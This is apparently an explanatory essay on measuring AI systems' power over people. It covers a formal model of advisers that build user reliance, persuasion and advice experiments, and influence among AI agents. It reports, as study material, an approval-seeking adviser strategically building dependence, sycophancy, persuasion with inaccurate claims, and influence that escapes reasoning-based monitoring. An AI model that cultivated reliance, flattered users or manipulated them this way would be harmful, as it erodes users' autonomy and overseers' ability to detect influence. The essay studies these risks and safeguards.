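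ε differs from both the compliance rate and M. In the earlier insurance example, 20 per cent of users chose insurer X without a recommendation and 35 per cent chose it with one. Solving (1 − ε) × 0.20 + ε × 1 = 0.35 gives an ε of about 0.19. The compliance rate of 0.35 is higher because it includes people who ignored the advice and chose X anyway. M is lower, at 0.15, because some of those who followed the advice would have chosen X without it.

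The second equation makes ε change from one round to the next:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η(m) × (1 − ε)

δ (delta) is the share of her reliance that fades each round, and η(m) (eta) is how strongly the message builds it. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. The factor 1 − ε is the room left for growth. For example, if ε is 0.20, δ is 0.05 and η is 0.10, the new ε is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.27. If the adviser keeps sending such messages, ε settles at η/(η + δ), which is two thirds here. With no decay it would approach 1.

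Neither equation has a term for the quality of the advice. The driver came to rely on the assistant because it was usually right, but in the model a useless message can build just as much reliance as a good one. Oberman left quality out deliberately, because he wants guarantees that hold however good or bad the advice is. This makes the model better suited to analyzing worst cases than to predicting how a typical user will behave.

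### Two definitions of power

Oberman defines the adviser's power as the largest shift it could cause from the person's default:

Dev(x, ε) = max over message strategies of TV(future with the adviser, default future)

x is the person's current situation, and TV is the total variation distance between the two futures. In a single round the largest possible shift is ε itself, provided that some message directs her to do something she would not otherwise do. An adviser facing an ε of zero therefore has no power.

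The person's power is what she can guarantee whatever the adviser tells her:

W(x, ε) = max over her plans of the min over the adviser's messages of V

V is the total value she gets, measured by her own goals, with later rounds counting for less. She picks the best plan she can, assuming the adviser will send the messages that are worst for her.

The definitions differ because one measures how much the person can still secure and the other measures how far the adviser could push events. An ability to wreck her plans therefore counts towards the adviser's power as much as an ability to improve them. A shift in behaviour would also be a poor measure of her losses. For example, an assistant might advise her to let a professional licence lapse, which changes nothing this month but leaves her with fewer jobs to choose from later.

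W also counts power that the adviser never uses. Oberman connects this to the republican idea of freedom, associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, on which people are unfree if someone can interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. A person whose adviser only recommends what she was going to do anyway loses nothing in practice, but her guarantee still falls as ε rises, because she could no longer fully resist if the advice changed.

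### Why more influence means a smaller guarantee

Oberman proves that if ε′ is at least as large as ε, then

W(x, ε′) ≤ W(x, ε)

for every goal the person might have. The proof works by imitation. An adviser with more influence can reproduce anything a less influential one could do, by using the excess to recommend whatever the person was about to do. It can therefore hurt her at least as much.

This requires the "echo" assumption, that for every action the person could take, some message or mix of messages recommends it and leads to the same results. The assumption suits a language model, which can write almost anything, but it fails for narrower systems. If a navigation device could only suggest routes better than any the driver knew, following it more would raise her guarantee.

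The proof also assumes that when she doesn't follow the advice, she ignores its content. A real driver might be told to take an unexpected turn, infer that there is traffic ahead and pick a third route. Oberman shows that the guarantee for such a person is the same as in the main model at ε = 0 and ε = 1. It is an open question whether the guarantee falls steadily between those values.

A second result limits the size of the loss:

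value she could secure alone − W ≤ ε / (1 − γ)²

γ is the discount rate, as in the formula for POWER. If each round is worth at most 1, the most she could ever get is 1/(1 − γ), or 20 when γ is 0.95. An ε of 0.01 can then cost her at most 4, a fifth of the total. At an ε of 0.05 the limit is 20, so it rules out nothing. A small influence in each round can do this much damage because one bad turn may spoil every round after it.

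### When building reliance pays

So far the model has assumed nothing about the adviser's goal. Oberman next supposes that the goal is approval, such as high ratings from the user, and that the adviser can send two kinds of message. An ordinary answer is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance. A reliance-building message is slightly less useful, so it immediately loses c points of approval. In every round, the user's reliance adds α × ε to approval, because people who already defer to an adviser question its answers less.

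In his example α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and reliance does not decay. Starting from ε = 0, one reliance-building message costs the adviser 0.1 now and raises ε, and so approval, by 0.01 in every later round. At γ = 0.95 those later rounds add up to 19 times the first-round gain, or 0.19, which is more than the cost. The adviser just breaks even when γ equals

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)) = 0.1 / 0.11 ≈ 0.909

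An adviser at or below this threshold of patience never gains by building reliance. Above it, the adviser sends its reliance-building messages first, because approval gained early lasts longer. Each one adds less than the one before, since there is less room left, and with no decay the adviser stops once ε reaches

ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ) / (αηγ) = 1 − 0.005 / 0.0095 ≈ 0.47

From zero this takes 64 rounds. A more patient adviser goes further, and at γ = 0.99 it stops at about 0.90.

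In each round of the example, the person chooses between a hard task, which she values at 1, and an easy one, which she values at 0. Alone, she always picks the hard task. Both of the adviser's messages push her towards the easy one, so her guarantee per round is 1 − ε, which falls from 1 to 0.53. Her actual loss is less certain, because Oberman also gives the adviser an echo message, which endorses the hard task and earns exactly as much approval as the ordinary answer. An approval-seeking adviser that has finished building reliance therefore has no reason to prefer the answer that hurts her.

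Building reliance may not be worthwhile in a short session, because the session may end before the gains make up for the initial loss. In a 15-round session that starts from zero, the first reliance-building message adds 0.097, slightly less than the 0.1 it takes away. In a 16-round session, it adds 0.102. The rest of the table applies the same comparison to longer sessions.

| Rounds in a session | Reliance-building messages | ε at the end |
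|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 12 | 0.11 |
| 60 | 34 | 0.29 |
| No limit | 64 | 0.47 |

The switch between 15 and 16 rounds is sharp, but the influence gained at the sixteenth is tiny. The threshold also depends heavily on the invented numbers. If each message built ten times as much reliance (η = 0.1), the adviser would start building reliance in three-round sessions. If reliance instead faded by 5 per cent a round, γ* would rise to 0.952, and the adviser with γ = 0.95 would never build any. Anyone applying the model to a real product would need to measure these quantities first.

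### What a check, a cap and a reset can bound

Suppose that a tester measures ε at launch, finds that users ignore the system, and certifies it as safe. Oberman's static protocol adds a test for each message, which must not shift behaviour by more than the current ε. Every message passes, because following advice with probability ε cannot shift behaviour by more than ε. The adviser in the example could therefore raise ε from zero to 0.47 without failing a test. Oberman shows that for any starting level below 1 and any loss short of total, a patient enough adviser will exceed that loss, so the launch measurement alone puts no useful limit on what the person can lose.

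The result concerns what a certificate can guarantee and does not imply that losses are large in every deployment. It also applies only to a one-time check. A tester who measured ε every month and compared it with a fixed limit would notice the growth, but Oberman leaves such adaptive safeguards to future work.

To compare other safeguards, he splits the person's loss into parts:

loss = damage already done + guarantee no longer available − credit for actual help

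A cap keeps ε below some level ε̄ permanently, whatever happens in the conversations. This limits the lost guarantee to ε̄/(1 − γ)², and to ε̄ per round in the two-task example. Nobody can set a person's reliance directly, but an institution can restrict when she gets advice. For example, if a hospital's doctors had to decide a third of cases without the system, ε averaged over all cases could not exceed two thirds, but the doctors would also miss good advice in those cases. Oberman adds that the people who enforce a cap may use the same systems, so the systems may influence the cap. The adviser also still has a reason to build reliance up to the cap, unless the cap is very low.

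A reset returns ε to a starting level after a fixed number of rounds. In the example, resetting ε to zero every 15 rounds removes the adviser's reason to build reliance. The reset does not limit how much reliance an adviser could build within a session for some other reason. Over 15 rounds, ε could rise from zero to 0.13, or from 0.40 to 0.48 for a trusting user who starts each session at that level.

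Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but a user still remembers earlier conversations after the assistant's memory is wiped. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Reported advice uptake rose over the sessions in every group, including the one whose chatbot kept nothing from earlier days. The rise was small, about 0.08 standard deviations per session, and some of it may reflect practice with the questionnaire, since there was no comparison group without a chatbot. Still, it suggests that a company cannot assume that deleting its chat logs resets ε. A break from the assistant would be closer to what the model requires, if reliance fades during the break.

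Neither safeguard repairs damage already done. Oberman gives the example of a bad situation that nobody can leave, such as having given up a job that no longer exists. If an adviser recommends resigning in every round and a cap holds ε at 0.05, the person has a 95 per cent chance of having resigned by the end of 60 rounds. Resets only slow this, because the adviser can rebuild some influence in each session. Both safeguards are therefore much more useful if they are in place from the first day than if they are added after someone discovers a problem.

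### What the model leaves out

The model uses one number for all of a person's compliance, but someone may follow an assistant's driving directions without thinking and ignore its health advice. People also follow advice partway. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then let them revise their choices after seeing an AI recommendation. Of those who revised, 95 per cent moved towards the recommendation, but they made only about half of the suggested change. In the model, each person would either adopt the whole recommendation or keep her own plan. The averages could be the same, but the risks differ. If the advice were ruinous, a minority would lose everything under the model, whereas most people would lose something if they adjusted partway, as they did in the experiment.

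The model also keeps the person's goals fixed, so it excludes Lukes's third dimension of power, the shaping of what people want. Experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human for this in future. If those people have come to prefer talking to an AI, it may no longer be right to measure their losses by what they wanted before.

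The model also treats skill as fixed. A driver who can no longer work out a route has lost an ability as well as a habit of checking, but T₀ still describes her as she was at the start. A reset would therefore restore her independence in the model, even though she still couldn't find her way without help. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models skill and reliance together, and finds that AI assistance can improve performance at first but eventually leave people performing worse than if they had never used it. In the paper's model, small differences in initial skill or reliance can lead to very different long-run results.

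### Data that would estimate ε and its growth

Oberman's paper does not estimate ε, η, δ, α or c from real users. An experiment could estimate ε at one moment by randomly assigning people different recommendations, as Choi and colleagues did. Half of their participants saw an aggressive portfolio that GPT-4 Turbo had produced in 2024, and the other half saw a conservative one from GPT-4o. About 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the participants' final portfolios. Under Oberman's first equation, that share estimates ε for one decision about pensions by people who had just made their own choice.

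Researchers would estimate growth by repeating the measurement on people who had used the assistant for different lengths of time. If ε rose from 0.20 to 0.26 over ten sessions with no decay, η would be about 0.008 per session. Researchers would estimate the rate of decay from a group that stopped using the assistant for a while. They would also need to assign message styles at random to learn which ones build reliance.

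Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a trial close to this last design. They altered the internal activations of a language model to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. People with the relationship-seeking versions scored 2.7 points higher on a 100-point scale of reliance, which covered acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it. Signs of attachment were strongest for moderately warm versions, so η may not keep rising as a system becomes warmer. Replacing the weekly questionnaire with randomly assigned recommendations would allow the trial to estimate directly how each style changes ε.

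Other evidence suggests that reliance can settle quickly. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. The flattering version narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to seek advice from AI and from friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The change appeared early and then persisted. If ε behaves the same way, fast growth that decay soon balances would fit it better than the slow, 64-round climb in Oberman's example. The experiment only weakly suggests this, because wanting advice is different from following it.

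The trial by Kirk and colleagues also casts doubt on the model's assumptions about the adviser's incentives. Oberman assumes that building reliance lowers approval at first and raises it later. In the trial, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Over the same month, they reported growing sadness when conversations ended. If approval means how engaging people find a system, c may be negative, and α may be close to zero or negative. An adviser would then build reliance for the immediate reward, however impatient it was, and keeping sessions short would not remove the incentive. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the warm and cold versions, so the incentive could depend on which rating a company trains its system to maximise.

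## Randomised experiments on persuasion and advice

When an experimenter randomly chooses which people talk to an AI system, the two groups are alike on average in everything else that might affect what they do. The control group's response rate is therefore the baseline, and subtracting it from the other group's rate estimates M.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, invited UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Some first talked to an AI system that tried to get them to sign, while a control group talked to one about a neutral topic. In the second of two studies, the persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points, so M was about 0.20.

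The comparison has to include people who end the conversation early. If a pushy system drives away people who disagree with it, those who remain will be unusually sympathetic, and the two groups will no longer be comparable.

### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments that measured attitudes, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes. Software randomly assigned each participant to discuss the position with a human persuader or a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, or to have a control chat on a non-political topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner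 was human.

Most of the humans had good reasons to try hard. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy positions themselves and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The 87 selected laypeople had done best in a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The top performer in each expert group won £1,000. The table gives the results in points on the agreement scale, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

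| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 selected laypeople | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

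The AI systems shifted agreement by about 13 points. For their coaching, the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed them, among other things, what the AI would have said in their place. The last row compares them only with AI conversations from the same experiment. In that comparison, AI's lead had been 6.0 points before the coaching, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

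A shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people changed their minds completely, so it does not measure a change in probability. The share of initial opponents who ended up supporting a position is closer to M. That share was 48 per cent among those who talked to an AI system and 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. With human persuaders as the baseline, M was 0.165 (0.129 to 0.201).

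Most of the lead seems to come from how much an AI system can write. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0, −1.7 to 1.6). Checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. A messaging platform might therefore be able to reduce this kind of power by limiting the length and speed of messages, without changing the model.

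The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children. It compared Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what donations achieve, with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6).

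The AI's effect was more than three times the canvassers', but their interval is so wide that the true ratio is uncertain. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1) is more certain. Much of this lead came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. The canvassers had to work by text, so the result doesn't show that an AI system would outperform them on a doorstep.

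These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which may be no effect. The researchers also gave the donation group a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and found that neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much people gave.

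### What makes a model more persuasive

The largest experiments on political persuasion varied the AI systems as well as the conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The experiments used the same kind of agreement scale, so the figures below are again in points.

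| Change | Additional shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of one from August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Selecting each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to supply facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
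| Personalisation | 0.4 |

At each turn, the researchers had one model write at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Persuasive power of this kind is therefore not limited to the companies with the largest models.

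The table also helps identify whose power the experiments measured. If an operator instructs the model to supply facts, the extra 2.3 points are the operator's effect on users through the model, as with the firm's hidden instruction in the insurance example.

The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. An automated fact-checker rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 62 per cent of claims as accurate when the instructions emphasised facts and 78 per cent when they did not. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the shift reached 15.9 points. About 30 per cent of the claims made in those combinations were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

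But false claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people change their minds. Telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In the later experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

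In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Together with the 14 per cent that remained after five to ten months in the later experiments, this suggests a gradual decline, although the models and issues differed.

### Changed attitudes and changed acts

Attitudes and actions are different scopes, and a system's power over one may be a poor guide to its power over the other. In the petition studies, Hackenburg and colleagues counted people as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website and pressed the button. One study compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the other compared eight persuasion strategies. The versions that most increased support for a petition did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in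 the second.

Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. A combination of all the strategies raised them by 23.7 points. One explanation is that the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among those who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A study that measured only attitudes would miss a system's power to make supporters act.

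The low correlations are less conclusive than they look, because the eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing, which left little variation to explain. They still show that ranking strategies by how much they change attitudes is a poor substitute for measuring their effect on signing.

People do not necessarily follow an adviser they find convincing. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery with a £97 prize and asked how much they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, with another person or with nobody. They rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice. However, the average pledge was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences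 was statistically significant.

This doesn't rule out an effect. Based on the reported test statistic, AI advice could have lowered the average pledge by up to about £10 or raised it by up to about £1, compared with no advice. Only people with an adviser stated a preference before the chat, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the advice.

ChatGPT-5.5's behaviour offers one reason for the small difference. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested a sum to a user, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It also endorsed what the user was doing in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. The persuasion experiments instructed AI systems to change people's minds, so they measured a power that an assistant may have but not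 normally use. Maier and colleagues came closer to measuring exercised power, because they told the model only that someone would ask for advice.

### Weight of advice

When advice is a number, researchers can ask people for an estimate before and after they receive it. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance towards the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

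Suppose a homeowner guesses that a repair will cost £100. An assistant says £160, and she settles on £130. The weight she gives the advice is (130 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she kept to £100 and 1 if she adopted the assistant's figure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites earlier research in which people typically moved about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate.

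If the assistant had also said £100, the denominator would be zero and the weight undefined. Excluding such cases from a study leaves out advice that confirms what people already think, even when it makes them confident enough to act. A small gap between the advice and the initial estimate can also make the weight misleadingly large. If the assistant says £102 and the homeowner settles on £110, the weight is 5, although she has raised her estimate by only £10.

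The weight also uses a different baseline from M. It compares a person's final estimate with her earlier one, but people may revise a guess because someone asks again. If similar homeowners who received no advice raised their estimates from £100 to £110, only £20 of the £30 increase came from the assistant, and the corrected weight would be 20/60, or about 0.33. Randomly assigning two different recommendations, as Choi and colleagues did with pension portfolios, avoids this problem.

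Even a corrected weight does not determine M, because it measures how far an estimate moves, not whether a particular response becomes more likely. Suppose the weight is 0.5 and every homeowner would have budgeted £100 without the assistant but budgets £130 with it. M is then 1 for the response "budgets at least £120" and 0 for "budgets at least £150".

### Advice that is wrong

Wrong advice is a better test than good advice of whether people would follow an AI system against their own interests, because people who follow good advice may only be recognising that it is good. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked students two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. In the first experiment, 123 students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular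 answer.

In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong, and students saw the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it argued against the student's answer to a question the student had been unsure about. Students switched to the model's answer 95 per cent of the time if it had always been right, 80 per cent if it had been right half the time, and 61 per cent if it had always been wrong.

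No control group reconsidered the fifth question alone, so Jones and colleagues used each student's stated confidence to calculate how often she would switch by chance. The average was 40 per cent. Subtracting that average would put M between about 0.2 and 0.55, but this range depends on their assumption that a completely unsure person switches half the time. The estimated effect of the track record is more reliable because they assigned track records at random. Four wrong answers instead of four right ones made students 34 percentage points less likely to switch.

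People made this adjustment only when they found out the correct answers. Jones and colleagues report that, across four experiments, people who received feedback were persuaded by a reliable model 67 per cent of the time and by an unreliable one 21 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 per cent for the reliable model and 48 per cent for the unreliable one. Reliance also tended to start high and fall when people saw errors, whereas in Oberman's example it grows slowly.

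Marcoccia and colleagues included a group without AI. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always say they didn't know. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. When people weren't paid for accuracy, those without AI answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and those with access to it answered 9.2 per cent correctly. Access to the AI therefore had an M of about −0.18 over correct answers.

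Access to the AI also made people much less willing to admit ignorance. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 per cent of questions without AI and 6 per cent with it. In another, people with AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without. In that experiment, paying people 10 cents for each correct answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one raised the share of correct answers among those with AI only from 10 to 17 per cent, partly, it seems, because they asked for advice less often.

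These figures show the effect of wrong advice, but not how often people receive it. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models such as GPT-5.5 often answered most of the film questions correctly. People also reject some bad advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when its reasons were poor. People have less to check in an answer about the colour of a uniform, since a wrong answer can sound as plausible as a right one.

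### The experiments in Dahl's terms

Dahl's components make it easier to see what each experiment measured. In the table, cost means what complying costs the respondent.

| Experiment | Scope | Domain | Means | Amount | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert persuaders, attitudes | Agreement with a policy | Paid online volunteers | 14-minute chat | About 13 points | None | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
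| Expert persuaders, donations | Share of £1 given away | Paid online volunteers | 10-minute chat | 21.3 pence | The gift | Not detectable after 4.5 months |
| 2025 political experiments | Agreement on 707 issues | Paid UK volunteers | 9-minute chat | 9.4 points on average | None | 36 to 42% left after a month (GPT-4o) |
| Petitions | Signing | Paid UK volunteers | 7-minute chat | M of 0.13 and 0.20 | A name and email address | Immediate effect only |
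| Lottery | Split of £97 | Paid online volunteers | 4-minute chat with a neutral adviser | £4.60 less, not significant | Up to £97 | Immediate effect only |
| Two-answer questions | Switching answers | Psychology students | Short chats arguing for one answer | 34 points less after a bad record | None | Five chats in one sitting |
| Film questions | Correct answers | Paid online volunteers | A wrong answer, on request or displayed automatically | M of −0.18 | 10 cents per error in some versions | Immediate effect only |

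As with most advice, the strength of these systems' power, in Harsanyi's sense, was zero. The clear effects on acts involved small ones, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a £1 bonus. It would be a mistake to apply the M of 0.20 for petitions to resignations or medical decisions. The experiment with the most money at stake found no clear effect, but its adviser also had no instructions to persuade, so we cannot tell which difference mattered.

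### Longer use, choice of topics and people outside the sample

Someone who uses an assistant every day may have hundreds of conversations in the months it takes the effect of one to fade. Repetition could maintain the effect, increase it or make people tired of the argument, and a study of a single conversation cannot show which. The longer trials of companion-like and personalised chatbots do not show this either, because they measured reliance and advice uptake by questionnaire. Comparing people who have the assistant with people who have to wait for it, as in the shopping example, would show what repetition does.

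The researchers also chose the policies, petitions and questions, so the AI systems could not control the agenda. In real use, an assistant that summarises the news may have more influence by leaving out a housing plan than by arguing for or against it. An experiment could randomly vary which issues an assistant mentions, then ask people weeks later which issues they think their local council should discuss.

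Participants had agreed to take part, and nearly all of them received money or course credit. In one of the film experiments, wrong answers that nobody had asked for had much the same effect as requested ones, so advice can influence people who do not seek it, although these people had still volunteered for the study. Outside an experiment, the total effect depends on how many people have the conversation. If one per cent of a million adults talked to the petition system and reacted as the volunteers did, the petition would gain about 1,970 signatures. If M were half as large and there were ten times as many conversations, it would gain about 9,850.

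An AI system can also affect people who never talk to it. A tenant may pay more because her landlord followed a chatbot's advice on rent, and a voter may change his mind after talking to a friend whom an AI system has persuaded. Comparing individual users with non-users would miss these effects, or even subtract them if non-users in the control group are affected too. To capture these effects, researchers would have to randomly assign whole towns or workplaces and measure everyone in them, whether or not they use the system.

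## Experiments on AI agents' influence over one another

Experiments on advice compare different people because a person's first attempt at a decision affects any second attempt. With simulated agents, an experimenter can save the simulation just before agent A acts, record what agent B does next, then restore the saved state and make A do something else. B's memory and surroundings are the same both times. If B chooses partly at random, the experimenter can often read the probabilities directly from B's neural network. The experimenter can therefore observe the baseline in Dahl's formula.

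### Comparing an act with its alternatives

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to reward agents for affecting one another. They measured the influence of A's act on B as

influence = the sum, over B's possible actions b, of P(b | act) × log₂ [P(b | act) / P(b)]

P(b | act) is the probability that B does b after what A actually did. P(b) is the average of that probability over all the acts A might have chosen, weighted by how likely each act was. The result, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if A's act made no difference to what B was likely to do.

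Suppose a purchasing agent can either threaten to cancel an order or stay silent. The supplier's agent ships by Friday with probability 0.9 after a threat and 0.3 after silence, so the threat has an M of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

| How often the purchasing agent threatens | Average probability of shipping | Influence of a threat | Influence of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.33 bits | 0.27 bits |
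| 90% | 0.84 | 0.02 bits | 1.04 bits |

The threats work equally well in both rows, but each one scores close to zero when the agent nearly always threatens. This is because the formula compares a threat with the agent's usual behaviour, whereas M compares it with silence. The formula is therefore better at finding the moments when A's choice mattered than at measuring how much power A has. Like the total variation distance, it measures the size of an effect but not its direction.

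The measure, averaged over A's actions, equals the mutual information between A's action and B's. This is close to empowerment, except that it concerns B's behaviour and uses how often A actually takes each action. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that empowerment could in principle measure influence over others, but leaves this for future work.

Jaques and colleagues tested their influence reward in two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which agents collect apples and do better as a group if they cooperate. Groups that included agents with this reward collected more apples in both games. In one run of Cleanup, one of these agents learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Another agent could then infer from its movement that there was an apple out of view.

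Influence was rare even in these groups. When the agents could send messages, an agent had more influence than its own average in fewer than 10 per cent of time steps. Agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues infer from this that the messages were useful to their recipients, since agents were free to ignore them. They add that this may depend on repeated contact, because an agent that lies will lose its influence only if it meets the same agents again.

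### Messages that change nothing

Observers who cannot rerun an episode may look for patterns in the messages instead. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) showed how this can mislead them in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. The paper distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what another agent does, and only positive listening involves power over the listener.

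Researchers trained pairs of agents to play simple games in which each agent chose an action and a table set both agents' rewards for each combination of actions. The rewards changed at random every round, and the agents could exchange messages before acting. One agent appeared to learn to announce its next move. In games with two actions each, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own action was 0.202.

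Lowe and colleagues then replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it, and trained the agents again. The figure was 0.198, even though an agent's messages could no longer affect the other agent. It fell to 0.028 when separate neural networks chose the actions and the messages. The original agents had used one network for both, so whatever shaped an agent's action also shaped its message.

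A direct test gave the same result. Lowe and colleagues changed the message sent by one of the original agents and recalculated the other's action probabilities. In 89 per cent of the two-action games and 99.9 per cent of the eight-action games, their measure was within 2 per cent of its value when messages have no effect. The agents had little reason to use the messages, because they could already predict each other's moves about as well from the reward table.

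Records can also hide real influence. If one agent always announces its move truthfully and the other always chooses the best reply, the message affects the listener's choice in every round. But the rewards change between rounds, and the best reply changes with them, so over many rounds the listener takes each action equally often after each message. A researcher who pooled the rounds would find no relationship between messages and actions.

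Replacing the messages an agent receives with others it might plausibly have received is a better test of their influence than switching them off. Neural networks can perform badly on any unfamiliar input, so an agent may fail when its messages go blank even if they contained no useful information.

### Language models that change one another's answers

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, applied a similar precaution to debates between language models. Three copies of a model answered a question separately, then in each of three further rounds read one another's answers and reasoning and answered again. In the control condition, the same agents reconsidered the same questions for as many rounds without seeing one another's responses. Comparing the two conditions separates the effect of the messages from the effect of thinking again, which few of the experiments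 on human advice could do. The study used 2,400 questions about facts, reasoning, morals and harmful requests, and three small models that anyone can download.

Debate made the agents agree more without making them much more accurate. Compared with a majority vote among agents that had not communicated, it raised accuracy by about one percentage point in two models and by a smaller, inconclusive amount in the third. Compared with the control, it raised the rate at which all three agents gave the same wrong answer by between 3.1 and 7.4 percentage points. In debates of twelve rounds, three agents together came to provide roughly one independent opinion, so an operator would be mistaken to count their agreement as three separate checks.

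Batra and colleagues also made agents answer immediately after reading the messages, before they could write any reasoning. Of the answers that the Qwen model went on to change during debates, 65.4 per cent had already changed to the final choice at this point, compared with 22.3 per cent of those it changed in the control condition. These are shares of the answers that changed, so they don't show how often debate changed an answer. In the explanations they wrote afterwards, agents were often defending a choice they had already made. Someone who monitors agents by reading their reasoning could therefore miss influence that occurred before the reasoning was written.

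The same text also had a different effect when the experimenters attributed it to the agent itself instead of to another agent. Claims about a source's track record affected answers more than claims about its professional status. An agent's reputation can therefore be part of the base of its power over other agents, even when that reputation is only a sentence someone added to the prompt.

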